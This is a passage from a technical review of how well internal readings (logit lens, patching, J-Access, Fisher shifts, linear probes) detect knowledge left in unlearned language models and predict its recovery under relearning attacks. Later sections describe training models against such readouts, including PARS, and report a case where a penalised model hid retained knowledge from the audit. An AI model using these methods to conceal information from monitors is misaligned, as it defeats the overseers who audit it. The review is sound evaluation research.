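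They tested stability on 150 unlearned models from eight methods, after rounding the weights to four bits and, separately, after one pass of fine-tuning on the forget set. For fine-tuning, they compared the change in each metric with its change in a retain-only model given the same training:

stability = 1 − |c_unl − c_ret| / (|c_unl| + |c_ret|)

Here c_unl and c_ret are the two changes. The calculation included only models that kept at least 80% of the original's general performance and counted as unlearned under the metric itself. The table gives results for the metrics computed from the model's internals and for the truth ratio, the output metric that best separated the two groups.

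| Metric | What it measures | AUC | Stability after rounding | Stability after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | Effect of patched states on the original model | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 |
| Truth ratio | Probability of right against wrong answers | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 |
| Logit lens | Probability of the fact, read directly at each layer | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 |
| Fisher information | Sensitivity of the most relevant weights | 0.712 | 0.583 | 0.946 |
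| CKA | Similarity of the hidden states' overall geometry | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 |

The depth score put about 26 of the 900 pairs of models in the wrong order, and the logit lens about 66. With only 30 models in each group, the standard errors of the two AUCs are roughly 0.02 and 0.04, so this difference alone doesn't settle which method is better. The AUC also measures only how well a score separates models trained on the facts from models that weren't. Nobody knows how much each of the 150 unlearned models retained, so we can't tell from the AUC whether the score ranks them correctly.

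A metric's score can stay the same after fine-tuning while the answers return, so a stable score doesn't necessarily predict recovery. This weakens Lee and colleagues' argument that a stable score could save developers from testing every model again after fine-tuning. ROUGE, which compares the wording of answers, scored only 0.203 on this stability test because the unlearned models' answers came back much faster than a retain-only model learned them, which is the change developers want to be warned about.

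The score agrees fairly well with J-Access, a vocabulary readout that Song and colleagues used to predict recovery. The rank correlation between the two is −0.72, which is negative because the score measures erasure while J-Access measures access.

Patching takes longer than the logit lens, but both take little compute. On one graphics card, patching took 19 seconds for a one-billion-parameter model and about three minutes for an eight-billion-parameter model, compared with 7 and 26 seconds for the lens.

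### When the lens and patching disagree

The logit lens and patching can give very different estimates of how much a fact has been erased. For one forget-set question, whose answer is "historical fiction", the erasure score was 0.801 with the logit lens and 0.209 with patching. The model had been unlearned through preference training that favoured "I don't know" over the original answer.

Lee and colleagues calculated both scores with the same ratios and weights. Their logit lens applies the original model's output matrix directly to each hidden state, whereas patching first runs the hidden state through the original model's remaining layers. The table shows the drops in log-probability at some layers.

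| Reading | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 | Layer 13 | Layer 15 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens: drop for retain-only model | 0.312 | 1.375 | 1.250 | 0.926 | 1.713 |
| Lens: drop for unlearned model | 0.812 | 1.375 | 2.062 | 2.465 | 0.436 |
| Lens: erasure ratio | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.254 |
| Patching: drop for retain-only model | 0.053 | 0.346 | 0.838 | 1.299 | 1.713 |
| Patching: drop for unlearned model | −0.059 | 0.039 | 0.088 | 0.299 | 0.436 |
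| Patching: erasure ratio | 0.000 | 0.113 | 0.105 | 0.230 | 0.254 |

At layer 13, patching in the retain-only model's states cut the average probability of the answer's tokens to about 27% of its normal level. The unlearned model's states cut it only to about 74%, so most of the information the original model needed to produce the answer was still there. The lens detected none of it at the same layer. At the last layer, the two methods are the same calculation because no layers remain to run.

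Lee and colleagues' explanation is that unlearning shifted the hidden states, so the output matrix could no longer decode them directly, but the original model's remaining layers could still convert them into a usable form. The lens figures support this: at layer 13, the drop for the unlearned model was 2.7 times the drop for the retain-only model. If the fact had simply been lost, the two drops should have been about equal, so the larger drop suggests a distortion. Capping the ratio at 1 hides this evidence, so the uncapped value would be worth reporting too.

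The lens can be inaccurate on ordinary models too. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) measured a systematic error of around 4 to 5 bits in most layers, which the tuned lens largely corrected. It also found that hidden states differ more the further apart the layers are. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the plain lens scored 0.002 on geography prompts at layer 27 of a Qwen model, while the tuned lens scored 0.576. Low lens scores in the middle of a network are therefore weak evidence that a fact is gone.

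### Would a fresh linear probe have the same weakness?

A freshly trained probe should cope much better with a shift of this kind. Suppose that unlearning rotates every hidden state by the same rotation R and then adds the same vector *v*:

h′ = R·h + v

The logit lens still applies its fixed matrix, so its scores change. If a probe with weights W and constants b could read the answers before, a new probe can read them with

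W′ = W·Rᵀ and b′ = b − W·Rᵀ·v

because W′·h′ + b′ equals W·h + b. A rotation doesn't change the size of the weights, so regularisation doesn't penalise the new probe any more than the old one. Training on the shifted states would find these weights, and accuracy would stay the same. The image classifiers that Gao and colleagues studied behaved much like this, since the old output matrix failed on the forgotten classes and a new one often worked. A transferred probe has fixed weights, so it would share the lens's weakness.

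Training a new probe may not correct for real shifts. If unlearning also shrinks the signal, the new probe needs larger weights, which regularisation may prevent. If the shift differs from question to question, there may be no single set of weights that decodes all the answers, although the model's later layers might still process them. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* found that training the lens didn't close the gap between what linear and nonlinear methods could detect.

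None of the 20 metrics that Lee and colleagues compare is a trained linear probe. They wanted a score that required no extra training, and they discuss earlier studies that used probes but don't test that method. The lens's lower AUC therefore isn't evidence against trained probes. TOFU includes wrong versions of its answers, so an experimenter could train truth probes on some forgotten authors, test them on others, and compare the AUC on the same 60 models.

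Even a successful probe wouldn't fully replace patching, which gives a separate score for each fact, including a name that no other author shares.

### The best of 32 noisy readings

Reporting the best layer from a sweep overstates the result with any measurement method. The highest of 32 independent readings is on average about 2.07 standard errors above the true value, which is 5.6 percentage points for a four-option probe at chance on 255 test questions.

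The usual significance test fails too. A single probe at chance exceeds 29.5% about one time in 20, but with 32 independent probes, at least one would exceed it about 81% of the time. The threshold would have to rise to about 33% to bring the risk of a false alarm back to one in 20.

In practice the layers aren't independent, and their probes are tested on the same questions, so their errors tend to be correlated. If the errors of every pair of layers had the same correlation *c*, the bias would be multiplied by √(1 − c). The table shows the average excess over 25% under that assumption.

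| Correlation between layers | Biology, 255 test questions | Chemistry, 82 test questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 points | 9.9 points |
| 0.5 | 4.0 points | 7.0 points |
| 0.75 | 2.8 points | 4.9 points |
| 0.9 | 1.8 points | 3.1 points |

Reporting the highest probe score across layers usually inflates the result more when the layers have similar scores. If the original model has a clear peak at layer 20, noise will rarely move the maximum far, and the reported score will be about right. But when the unlearned model's scores are flat across layers, any layer can score highest by chance, so comparing the two maxima makes the unlearned model look closer to the original than it is.

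Shuffling the labels gives a threshold that accounts for the correlation between layers. The experimenter shuffles the labels, repeats the whole sweep and records the highest score, then does this a few hundred times. Rupa and Andy used 200 shuffles for the best of five depths in Pythia-70M, and 5% of the shuffled results reached 0.929 or more by chance. The threshold was this high partly because they had very few passages and partly because they counted a consistently wrong probe as equally informative (an accuracy of 0.1 became 0.9).

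A simpler remedy is to choose the layer on separate data. For WMDP biology, an experimenter could train the probes on 764 questions, pick the best layer using another 255, and report that layer's accuracy on the remaining 254. The choice may be slightly wrong, but lucky results on the 255 questions used to make it can't raise the reported accuracy. Song and colleagues chose a band of layers for J-Access using questions about a separate set of authors, which also prevents questions about one author from influencing both the choice and the result.

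Researchers can also choose the layers without looking at the unlearned model. The Unlearning Depth Score selects and weights layers using only the original and retain-only models. A linear-probe study could similarly use the layer where the probe performs best on the original model. This keeps all the remaining questions for the final test, but it could miss an answer that unlearning has left readable only at another layer.

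Choosing a layer also requires care when the aim is to predict recovery. Suppose an experimenter has 20 unlearned models and picks the layer whose probe scores correlate best with later recovery. If the scores were noise and the layers independent, the best correlation among 32 layers would still average between 0.4 and 0.5. Testing more questions per model wouldn't solve this, because the correlation would still be calculated over only 20 models. The experimenter would have to choose the layer using one group of models and test the prediction on another.

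## Does a reading taken before an attack predict how much comes back?

Testing whether a reading predicts recovery requires many unlearned models. The experimenter takes a reading from each one, attacks the model, and checks whether the models with the strongest traces recovered the most. Song and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind on language models. They used J-Access, a fixed readout into the model's vocabulary that is related to the logit lens. J-Access is never trained on the forgotten answers, so we can't infer from their results how well a trained linear probe would predict recovery.

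### How J-Access reads a model

Because unlearning can shift the hidden states and mislead the logit lens, J-Access first estimates what the remaining layers would do to them. The estimate is an average Jacobian, a table of how much each number in a later hidden state changes when each number in the earlier one changes slightly:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_later / ∂h_ℓ

The average runs over ordinary text, and over the current and later token positions, because a hidden state can't influence earlier tokens. The readout is then

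scores = W_U · Norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ)

W_U is the output matrix and Norm is the model's rescaling step before the output. Apart from the rescaling, each token in the vocabulary has one fixed row of weights at each layer, so J-Access has the same form as a linear probe. But J-Access derives its weights from how the model processes ordinary text, whereas a probe learns them from labelled forget-set questions. J-Access therefore can't learn the answers itself, but it may miss an answer that lies along a direction the later layers don't normally use.

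Song and colleagues applied it to TOFU's largest forget set. Each question refers to a forgotten author without revealing the target. In the main version, the identity level, the target is any token of the author's name. A second version, the knowledge level, also includes words from the answer, except common words and those that could be inferred from the question. A target counts as accessible if any of its tokens ranks in the top ten by score at any position read, in any layer within a middle-to-late band.

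J-Access ignores questions on which the unlearned model itself produces a target token, since ordinary tests already detect those. For the remaining questions, it compares the share with an accessible target in three models:

J-Access = (unlearned − retain-only) / (original − retain-only)

Suppose the unlearned model fails to produce the target on 80 questions. The target is accessible on 44 of them (55%) in the unlearned model, 16 (20%) in the retain-only model and 60 (75%) in the original. J-Access is then (55 − 20)/(75 − 20), or 0.64. The retain-only model's rate is above zero because a match can occur by chance at any of several tokens, layers and positions. A J-Access of 0 means the targets are no more accessible than in the retain-only model, and 1 means they are as accessible as in the original.

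### The audit of 398 models

Song and colleagues ran this audit on 398 publicly released models, made with eight unlearning methods and many training settings. In 85% of the models, the targets were more accessible than in the retain-only model. The difference was statistically significant in 73%, after correcting for multiple tests. The median J-Access was 0.69, so the typical model had moved less than a third of the way from the original to the retain-only model.

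| Method | Above retain-only level | Significantly above | Median J-Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" training (IdkNLL) | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| UNDIAL | 100% | 96% | 0.88 |
| RMU | 83% | 67% | 0.88 |
| AltPO | 85% | 67% | 0.75 |
| GradDiff | 85% | 68% | 0.62 |
| SimNPO | 98% | 88% | 0.62 |
| Preference training for "I don't know" (IdkDPO) | 87% | 78% | 0.59 |
| NPO | 46% | 26% | 0.00 |

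AltPO trains the model to prefer plausible alternative answers, and UNDIAL trains it to copy an adjusted version of its own output. The result for plain "I don't know" training is consistent with the Unlearning Depth Score, which also showed the facts almost untouched in a model trained this way.

RMU's median is high, even though letter probes found almost nothing in the WMDP experiments. The two results come from different benchmarks and instruments, and the released models include settings under which RMU barely worked. In a smaller comparison, Song and colleagues reported a J-Access of 0.05 for RMU settings that erased the facts deeply and 0.59 for settings that did not. The name of the method is therefore a poor guide to how much knowledge a particular model has kept.

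Three checks support the readout. The signal was absent for similar authors the models had never seen, it was stronger for the actual targets than for matched decoys, and it stayed about the same when the experimenters recalculated the Jacobian on the unlearned model.

### The relearning test

To test whether a reading predicts how much comes back, Song and colleagues attacked a subset of the models, chosen to cover all eight methods and a range of forgetting scores. They fine-tuned each model on questions about some of the forgotten authors and tested it on questions about the others. They also ran the same attack on the retain-only model.

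They measured recovery in two ways. The first, excess recovery, is the share of questions the unlearned model recovered minus the share the retain-only model recovered. A question counted as recovered if, before the attack, the wording of the model's answer matched the reference less than half as well as the original model's answer did, and after the attack it matched at least half as well. The second, steps to recover, is the number of updates it took for the average probability of the right answers on the held-out authors to reach half its level in the original model.

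The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and run from −1 to +1. The last column converts each correlation into the chance of using J-Access to correctly pick which of two randomly chosen models recovers faster or more fully, assuming the underlying relationship is roughly normal. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Comparison | Correlation | Two models ordered correctly |
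|---|---|---|
| Excess recovery, all attacked models | +0.35 | 62% |
| The same, controlling for forgetting and utility scores | +0.33 | 61% |
| Excess recovery, within each method | +0.45 | 65% |
| Excess recovery, within each method, knowledge level | +0.71 | 76% |
| Excess recovery, only models that pass the forgetting test | +0.18 | 56% |
| Steps to recover | −0.70 | 75% |

Higher J-Access went with more recovery in fewer steps. The +0.33 shows that J-Access adds information beyond the two standard output scores, one for forgetting and one for general usefulness. The results within methods matter too, since a readout could otherwise score well just by distinguishing weak methods from strong ones.

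The reliability of these correlations depends on how many models Song and colleagues attacked, but their main text describes the models as a stratified subset without giving the number. At the usual 5% level, a correlation of 0.70 is significant with at least nine models, one of 0.35 with at least 34, and one of 0.18 with about 126. Regardless of the total, the correlation with excess recovery was positive within all eight methods. If each method were equally likely to give a positive or negative correlation, all eight would be positive by chance once in 256 times.

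The −0.70 may overstate how well J-Access predicts recovery. The steps measure doesn't subtract the retain-only model's result, and it starts from wherever unlearning left the model. If a model still gives the right answers 40% of their original probability, it needs only a few steps to reach 50%. Such a model would probably also have high J-Access, because unlearning hardly worked. The control for forgetting scores applies to excess recovery, so it doesn't show whether the −0.70 would hold after a similar adjustment.

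The +0.71 comes from the secondary version of the measure and should be compared with the +0.45 for the main version, because both correlations are within methods. The improvement is plausible because the secondary version tests for words from the answer, which are closer to what the attack brings back than the author's name is. A model could link a question to Carmen Montenegro without retaining her genre. The advantage should still be confirmed on a new set of models before anyone relies on it.

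The +0.18 figure is the most relevant to developers and the least encouraging. A model passes TOFU's forgetting test if a statistical comparison can't clearly distinguish its answers from those of the retain-only model. Developers would normally discard the models that fail, so they need a readout that can rank the ones that pass. A ranking that is right 56% of the time would be little help in choosing between two candidates. Some decline is expected, because the passing models are more alike, which leaves less variation to predict.

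Song and colleagues also compared recovery with the Unlearning Depth Score for a few settings they had picked as clear cases. GradDiff and RMU settings with depth scores of at least 0.97 recovered 2.5% and 0% of the questions. Settings of the same methods that scored 0.34 and 0.17 recovered 80% and 69.5%. J-Access separated the two groups just as well. Choosing extreme cases makes any relationship look stronger, so the comparison doesn't show how well either measure ranks the models in between.

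### Which facts come back?

A company can't tell from a reading of a whole model whose personal details are at risk. Song and colleagues therefore tested whether the readings could predict which individual questions the model would answer correctly again after the attack. They scored each question by the highest rank its target tokens reached in the chosen layers, and left out questions the model could answer before the attack.

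The measure is again AUC, which here is the chance that a question whose answer came back had a stronger reading than one whose answer didn't. The table gives the median AUC across models.

| Reading taken before the attack | AUC |
|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.582 |
| Best of six tests for whether a text was in the training data | 0.579 |
| J-Access, knowledge level | 0.555 |
| Logit lens | 0.548 |
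| J-Access, knowledge level, with the direction fixed in advance | 0.504 |

None of these measures predicts recovery well. The last row is the fairest test of J-Access because the experimenters decided beforehand that a stronger reading should mean more recovery. Otherwise, an AUC of 0.45 could be turned into 0.55 by reversing the predicted direction. Adding J-Access to a model with the other predictors improved its AUC by only 0.0002.

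Song and colleagues' explanation is that unlearning blocks a pathway many facts share but leaves the facts in place. In their account, fine-tuning on a few authors reopens the pathway, and which other facts return then depends largely on the details of the attack. J-Access would measure how far unlearning has displaced the pathway, which is a property of the whole model. Earlier results fit this explanation. Deeb and Roger restored facts by training on unrelated ones, and removing a single direction from an RMU model brought back much of its biology knowledge.

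Chance alone could explain why forecasts work better for whole models than for single facts. Whether a question counts as recovered depends on an all-or-nothing threshold for the wording of one answer, and a slightly different attack might have produced a different list of recovered questions. If that list is mostly due to chance, no reading could predict it, but averaging over many questions would cancel much of the chance variation.

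Repeating the attack on the same model with different random seeds and different training authors would help decide between these explanations. If the same questions recovered every time, something about those facts makes them return, and the current readings are missing it. If different questions recovered each time, no reading, however accurate, could predict which individual facts would return.

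### Changes in parameter sensitivity

Ataee and Triantafillou looked for a forecast in the weights instead of the hidden states. Their measure, called CoFi, starts with how sensitive the loss on a text is to each weight. For weight θᵢ, the sensitivity is

Fᵢ = average over forget-set texts of (∂L/∂θᵢ)²

They calculate this for the original and unlearned models and express the change as a percentage:

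shift = 100 × ‖F_original − F_unlearned‖ / ‖F_original‖

A large shift means the weights now affect the forgotten material differently, which could reflect removal, suppression or damage. Ataee and Triantafillou unlearned WMDP's biology and computer security material from Llama-3.1-8B with 12 methods and report results for the same relearning attack on 11 of the resulting models. Across those 11, the shift on forget-set text correlated at 0.65 with the accuracy regained after the attack (p = 0.030).

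The Spearman correlation of 0.65 is very uncertain because it comes from only 11 models. Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), converts 0.65 to 0.775. The standard error of z for a Spearman correlation is about √(1.06/(n − 3)), or 0.364 here. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives an approximate 95% interval of 0.06 to 0.90, so the true relationship could be anywhere from nearly absent to very strong.

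Three of the 11 models had collapsed. Among the other eight, the Spearman correlation was 0.68 (p = 0.062), with an interval from about −0.07 to 0.94 by the same method.

| Models | Shift on forget-set text | Share of accuracy lost in unlearning | Accuracy regained in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly changed: ATU, RSV, Obliviate | 0.03–0.08% | −0.5% to 0.6% | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Changed but still working: RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 6.1–7.6% | 9–54% | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
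| Collapsed: gradient ascent, GradDiff, LoKU+FILA | 2.8–14.2% | 55–59% | 0 to 1.2 points |

The first three models had forgotten almost nothing, so they had almost nothing to regain. They have the smallest shifts and the smallest recoveries of the eight working models. The split between these three and the other five would alone produce an average correlation of about 0.71, even if the order within each group were random. The observed correlation of 0.68 is no higher, so among these eight models the shift only distinguishes those that had forgotten something from those that had not, which an ordinary accuracy test already does.

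Accuracy may even predict recovery better than the shift does. Adaptive-RMU, a variant of RMU, lost 54% of its accuracy and regained 30.2 points, while RMU lost 48% and regained 27.4. The shift was smaller for Adaptive-RMU (6.4%) than for RMU (7.1%), so it ranks the two in the wrong order. DPO, a form of preference training, had the largest shift of the five changed models, but it had lost only 9% of its accuracy and so had little to regain.

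The shift is more helpful for spotting collapse. On general text from Wikipedia, it was above 11% for the three collapsed models and at most 2.2% for the five that changed but still worked. A developer who saw only that the model unlearned with gradient ascent regained nothing might think it resisted the attack. The shift on general text indicates that the model was broken, though a test of general accuracy would too. Ataee and Triantafillou say that a large shift isn't proof of lasting removal.

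*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports a seemingly opposite relationship. It compares the geometry of hidden states before and after unlearning, without a trained probe. In some models, performance collapsed but the hidden states largely kept their structure, and performance recovered quickly. In others, the structure changed a great deal, and recovery was difficult or impossible. Standard output scores were similar in both cases.

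The two findings can both hold if recovery first rises and then falls with how much unlearning changed the model. A model that hardly changed has nothing to recover, one that changed moderately recovers, and one that changed drastically can't. A single correlation describes such a curve badly, and its sign depends on which models the experiment includes. A study of linear probes could have the same problem, because a probe succeeds both on a model that never lost the knowledge and on one that still has it but doesn't show it in its outputs.

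### Trained linear probes

No published study seems to have trained linear probes on a large set of unlearned language models, attacked the models and checked whether the probes predicted the outcome. The experiment on edited facts about athletes comes closest, but it compared only a few kinds of edit. A larger comparison exists for image classifiers.

Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, used ten unlearning methods to make ResNet-18, a small image network, forget one class at a time. They then froze each resulting network, trained a linear probe on real labelled pictures, and recorded the probe's accuracy on new pictures of the forgotten class.

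They also attacked each network without using any pictures. The attack generates random vectors in the space of the last hidden states and lets the network's own output matrix classify them. It relabels the vectors that the network was least sure about as the forgotten class, keeps the most confident ones under their existing labels, and retrains only the output matrix. Recovery is a score that combines two quantities:

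score = 2·G·K / (G + K)

G is the rise in accuracy on the forgotten class, and K is 1 minus any fall in accuracy on the other classes. A network that labels every picture as an aeroplane would have a high G but a low K, so it would not get a high score.

The table averages the published results over the ten forgotten classes for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10: probe | CIFAR-10: recovery | CIFAR-100: probe | CIFAR-100: recovery |
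|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 79.9% | 0.48 | about 80% | 0.61 |
| Fine-tuning on the other classes | 92.6% | 0.47 | 83.4% | 0.47 |
| Negative Gradient | 86.0% | 0.66 | 72.4% | 0.75 |
| Negative Gradient+ | 81.8% | 0.37 | 74.6% | 0.79 |
| Random labels | 89.7% | 0.74 | 73.1% | 0.85 |
| Boundary Shrink | 89.4% | 0.73 | 72.8% | 0.86 |
| Learn to Unlearn | 85.9% | 0.67 | 72.5% | 0.84 |
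| SCRUB | 91.6% | 0.49 | 73.4% | 0.83 |
| Bad Teacher | 92.4% | 0.95 | 75.2% | 0.96 |
| SalUn | 91.3% | 0.82 | 82.3% | 0.50 |
| DELETE | 95.6% | 0.96 | 81.0% | 0.73 |

Ranking the ten methods by both columns gives a Spearman correlation of +0.47 on CIFAR-10 (approximate interval −0.25 to 0.85) and −0.53 on CIFAR-100 (−0.87 to 0.18). With ten methods, neither is significant. Subtracting the retrained network's scores wouldn't change the correlations, because it lowers every method's score by the same amount and so keeps the rankings the same.

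On CIFAR-100, the probe would have been a misleading safety check. After seven of the ten methods, the attack worked better than it did on the retrained network, even though the probe was less accurate, which would suggest that nothing of the class survived. The probe erred in the opposite direction for fine-tuning on the other classes, which had the highest probe score and the lowest recovery.

The attack may be part of the problem, because a probe learns from real pictures of the forgotten class, while this attack has to rely on random vectors that happen to point in a useful direction. Dehghani and colleagues report another attack, which uses five real pictures to rebuild the output row for the forgotten class. Its recovery scores correlate with probe accuracy at +0.43 on CIFAR-10 and −0.38 on CIFAR-100, so using real pictures doesn't remove the disagreement. Both attacks change only the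 output matrix, so these results don't show what would happen if an attacker retrained the whole network.

Comparing classes within a single method is similar to asking which individual facts return. On CIFAR-10, classes with higher probe accuracy tended to recover better, with an average within-method correlation of +0.46 over the ten methods. But the correlation was +0.47 for the retrained networks, which had never learned the classes they were recovering, so probe accuracy apparently reflected which kinds of picture are easy to tell apart. On CIFAR-100, the average within-method correlation was weaker, at +0.27. The results on image networks give no reason to expect probe accuracy alone to rank unlearning methods reliably.

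Evidence from language models is more favourable, but it doesn't involve unlearning. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) made new facts from a relation that a model already knew, such as which continent a city is in, by giving each answer an arbitrary animal label. If Europe is labelled "crab", the new fact about Paris is "crab". They fine-tuned the model on the labels for some cities and tested it on others, which it could get right only by using what it already knew about their continents.

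Across 11 language models and 70 relations, a relation that was easier to read linearly before fine-tuning generalised better afterwards. This held after controlling for the model's accuracy on the original relation, the number of training examples and how often the subjects appeared in the pretraining text. Changing the labels, or using names from 13 other categories instead of animals, made little difference.

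This resembles relearning in that both involve fine-tuning on some items and testing on the rest, and both work only if the model can connect stored information to a new output. It suggests that a linear probe can indicate which knowledge fine-tuning can use, beyond what the model's own accuracy shows.

The fine-tuned models' mistakes supported the same conclusion. When a model gave a city the wrong label, such as the label for Asia for Munich, the experimenters could translate it back into the continent it stood for. These wrong answers were more often among the linear probe's top choices for the city than among the original model's. The probe therefore gave information about individual items, which J-Access could not do for forgotten facts. But nobody had trained these models to suppress anything, and unlearning could break the connection between what a probe reads and what fine-tuning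 can access.

The small transformers in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* did forget, and their relearning slowed down while a linear probe still scored close to 100%. The score may have stayed high partly because the experimenters trained a probe at the input and after every layer, then reported the highest accuracy. That maximum stays near 100% as long as one layer keeps the information, even if it has faded from all the others. The average accuracy over layers, or the number of layers at which the probe still works, might give a better forecast.

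A probe that always scores near its maximum can't predict differences in how much knowledge comes back. In the tiny model that Rupa and Andy edited, for example, the probe score stayed perfect after every edit. A useful test needs unlearned models that vary in both probe score and recovery.

The 398 public models would provide that variation. An experimenter could train a truth probe on questions about half of the forgotten authors and test it on the other half, then fine-tune the model on the first half and measure recovery on the second. The probe and the attack would both use the same labelled answers. The experimenter would need about 66 models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.35, or about 31 for a correlation of 0.5. The probe should also predict recovery better than the probability that the model assigned to the right answers before the attack, since that is even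 easier to measure.

### Recovery by prompting

All these forecasts concern attacks that change the weights. Song and colleagues, and Ataee and Triantafillou, tested their measures against relearning. Lee and colleagues tested whether theirs stayed stable under relearning and after rounding the weights. No study seems to have tested whether a reading predicts which models will reveal unlearned knowledge, or which facts will come back, when the prompt is changed.

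The closest available evidence comes from Jang and colleagues' experiments with irrelevant text, where probes on the plain questions did not predict that the ELM model would recover, though two models are too few to establish a correlation. Ataee and Triantafillou similarly note that their own measure depends on the texts used to calculate it, so it could miss knowledge that appears only under a different style of prompt.

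Recovery might still be easier to predict for prompts than for fine-tuning. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so any fact that a paraphrase brings out must already be accessible in the model, and no training run adds randomness to the result. An experimenter could take the questions that an unlearned model fails in their original wording, read the hidden states, and then ask each question in 15 other ways. The readings might identify the facts that return under a paraphrase even though they fail to identify those that return after fine-tuning. The test needs no retraining, and writing the paraphrases is practical, since Singh and colleagues did so for their own evaluation.

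## Does the reading stay informative when a model is trained against it?

J-Access predicted recovery in models whose developers had not tried to lower it. A developer who sees a high score will want to lower it, and could do so by adding the score to the training loss. But training may then lower the score without removing the knowledge.

### Why optimisation can break a predictor

In ordinary unlearned models, a low reading and low recovery can have the same cause. If unlearning has removed an author's details, no readout can detect them and fine-tuning on other authors can't restore them. But training against the readout rewards any change that lowers the score, even if the details remain in the model. For example, J-Access counts only the top ten tokens, so it misses a target token that training has moved from eighth to twelfth place.

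A linear readout has a similar weakness. If the penalty is (w·h)², where *w* is the readout's direction and *h* is the hidden state, its gradient with respect to *h* is 2(w·h)w. The penalty therefore pushes the hidden state only along *w*. If the hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, the same information could survive in any of the other 4,095.

Using the score to choose among finished models is less risky than training against it, because choosing doesn't change the models' weights. If a developer picks the model with the lowest J-Access score out of 50, that score will typically be about 2.2 standard deviations below average. With a correlation of 0.35 between J-Access and recovery, we would expect the chosen model's recovery to be about 0.8 standard deviations below average, a smaller improvement than the score suggests.

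Training a model against a readout can make the readout understate the information that remains. Researchers saw this well before anyone applied such training to unlearning. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) trained a text classifier to hide a demographic attribute of the writer from a second network, the adversary. The adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, about chance, but a new network with the same architecture, trained on the same data, reached 56.0%. Training had removed some of the information, but less than the adversary's accuracy indicated.

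*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that, even with linear classifiers, an adversarial probe can be exactly as accurate on a network that keeps some of the unwanted feature as on one that has removed it. The proof assumes that the wanted and unwanted labels agree on the examples closest to the decision boundary.

### Penalising J-Access

Song and colleagues added a penalty on accessible targets to an unlearning objective. They trained models with penalty weights of 0, 5 and 10, with three random seeds each, and tested how much knowledge came back under relearning. The table compares these models with the ones they had used the Unlearning Depth Score to pick as clear cases of deep or shallow unlearning. IdkDPO is preference training that favours "I don't know".

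| Model | J-Access | Depth score | General usefulness | Questions recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight 0 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 28.3% |
| Penalty weight 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 34.7% |
| Penalty weight 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 38.7% |
| GradDiff, deep | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 2.5% |
| GradDiff, shallow | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 80.0% |
| RMU, deep | 0.05 | 0.99 | – | 0.0% |
| RMU, shallow | 0.59 | 0.17 | – | 69.5% |
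| IdkDPO | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 2.0% |

The penalty lowered J-Access by 0.12, but recovery of the unlearned knowledge rose by about 10 percentage points. A developer who looked only at J-Access would have chosen the model that recovered the most knowledge. Because the depth score hardly changed, Song and colleagues conclude that the model learned to hide evidence from the audit.

General damage to the model may also have contributed to the extra recovery. Usefulness fell from 0.53 to 0.47 as the penalty grew, and fine-tuning can repair damage as well as restore knowledge. Penalising the readout for unrelated words until usefulness fell by the same amount would show how much of the extra recovery came from damage alone.

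The penalty also had a limited effect on J-Access, which remained at 0.55, far above the 0.05 and 0.09 of the deeply unlearned models. We therefore don't know what would happen if training brought it close to zero. A stronger penalty might hide the knowledge better, or it might eventually remove it.

The deep GradDiff model shows that low J-Access and low recovery can occur together in a working model. Its usefulness was 0.56, compared with 0.44 for the shallow version, so general collapse probably doesn't explain its resistance. The RMU comparison is less certain because it has no usefulness score. On WMDP, Ataee and Triantafillou found that RMU models don't always resist relearning.

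The developer couldn't have spotted the problem with the penalised models from the depth score, which stayed between 0.75 and 0.78 while recovery rose. The model with a penalty weight of 5 and the IdkDPO model had similar depth scores, 0.78 and 0.81, but the first recovered 34.7% of the questions and the second 2.0%. Their J-Access scores were further apart, at 0.57 and 0.15. J-Access was misleading about the effect of the penalty, but it still separated the penalised models from a model that resisted the attack.

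### Training against decoders that adapt

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* proposes a method called Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS), which trains a model against the kind of generative probe that the paper uses to detect hidden knowledge. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose several layers. The experiments used layers 8, 10, 12 and 14 of a one-billion-parameter Llama model for TOFU, and layers 24, 26, 28 and 30 of Llama-2-7B for the news half of MUSE.
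2. At each layer, train a decoder to predict forget-set text from the model's hidden states.
3. Add up the decoders' losses to get L_probe. A low value means that the hidden states still give away the text.
4. Update the model to minimise L_forget + α·L_retain − (β/m)·L_probe, where *m* is the number of layers.
5. Retrain the decoders as the model changes, because the objective uses the best decoders for the current model.

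L_forget is the NPO loss, and L_retain is the ordinary training loss on the retain set. The constants α and β balance the three goals. Because of the minus sign, training pushes the model to make even the best decoders fail.

Retraining the decoders limits how far the model can raise their loss. A decoder with all its weights at zero gives every token the same probability, so with Llama-2's 32,000 tokens its loss is ln 32,000, or about 10.4 nats per token. The best decoder's loss can't be higher than that. A frozen decoder's loss has no such limit. The model could shift its hidden states until the frozen decoder gave the correct answer almost no probability, even though a new decoder could still recover it.

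The experimenters then fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set. The table compares PARS with NPO, the method it builds on, and with SAM, a version of NPO designed to resist relearning. For MUSE, the knowledge score measures how many of the expected keywords appear in answers, and the verbatim score measures how closely the model's continuation of an article matches the original. For TOFU, the score is the percentage of answers that imply the correct one.

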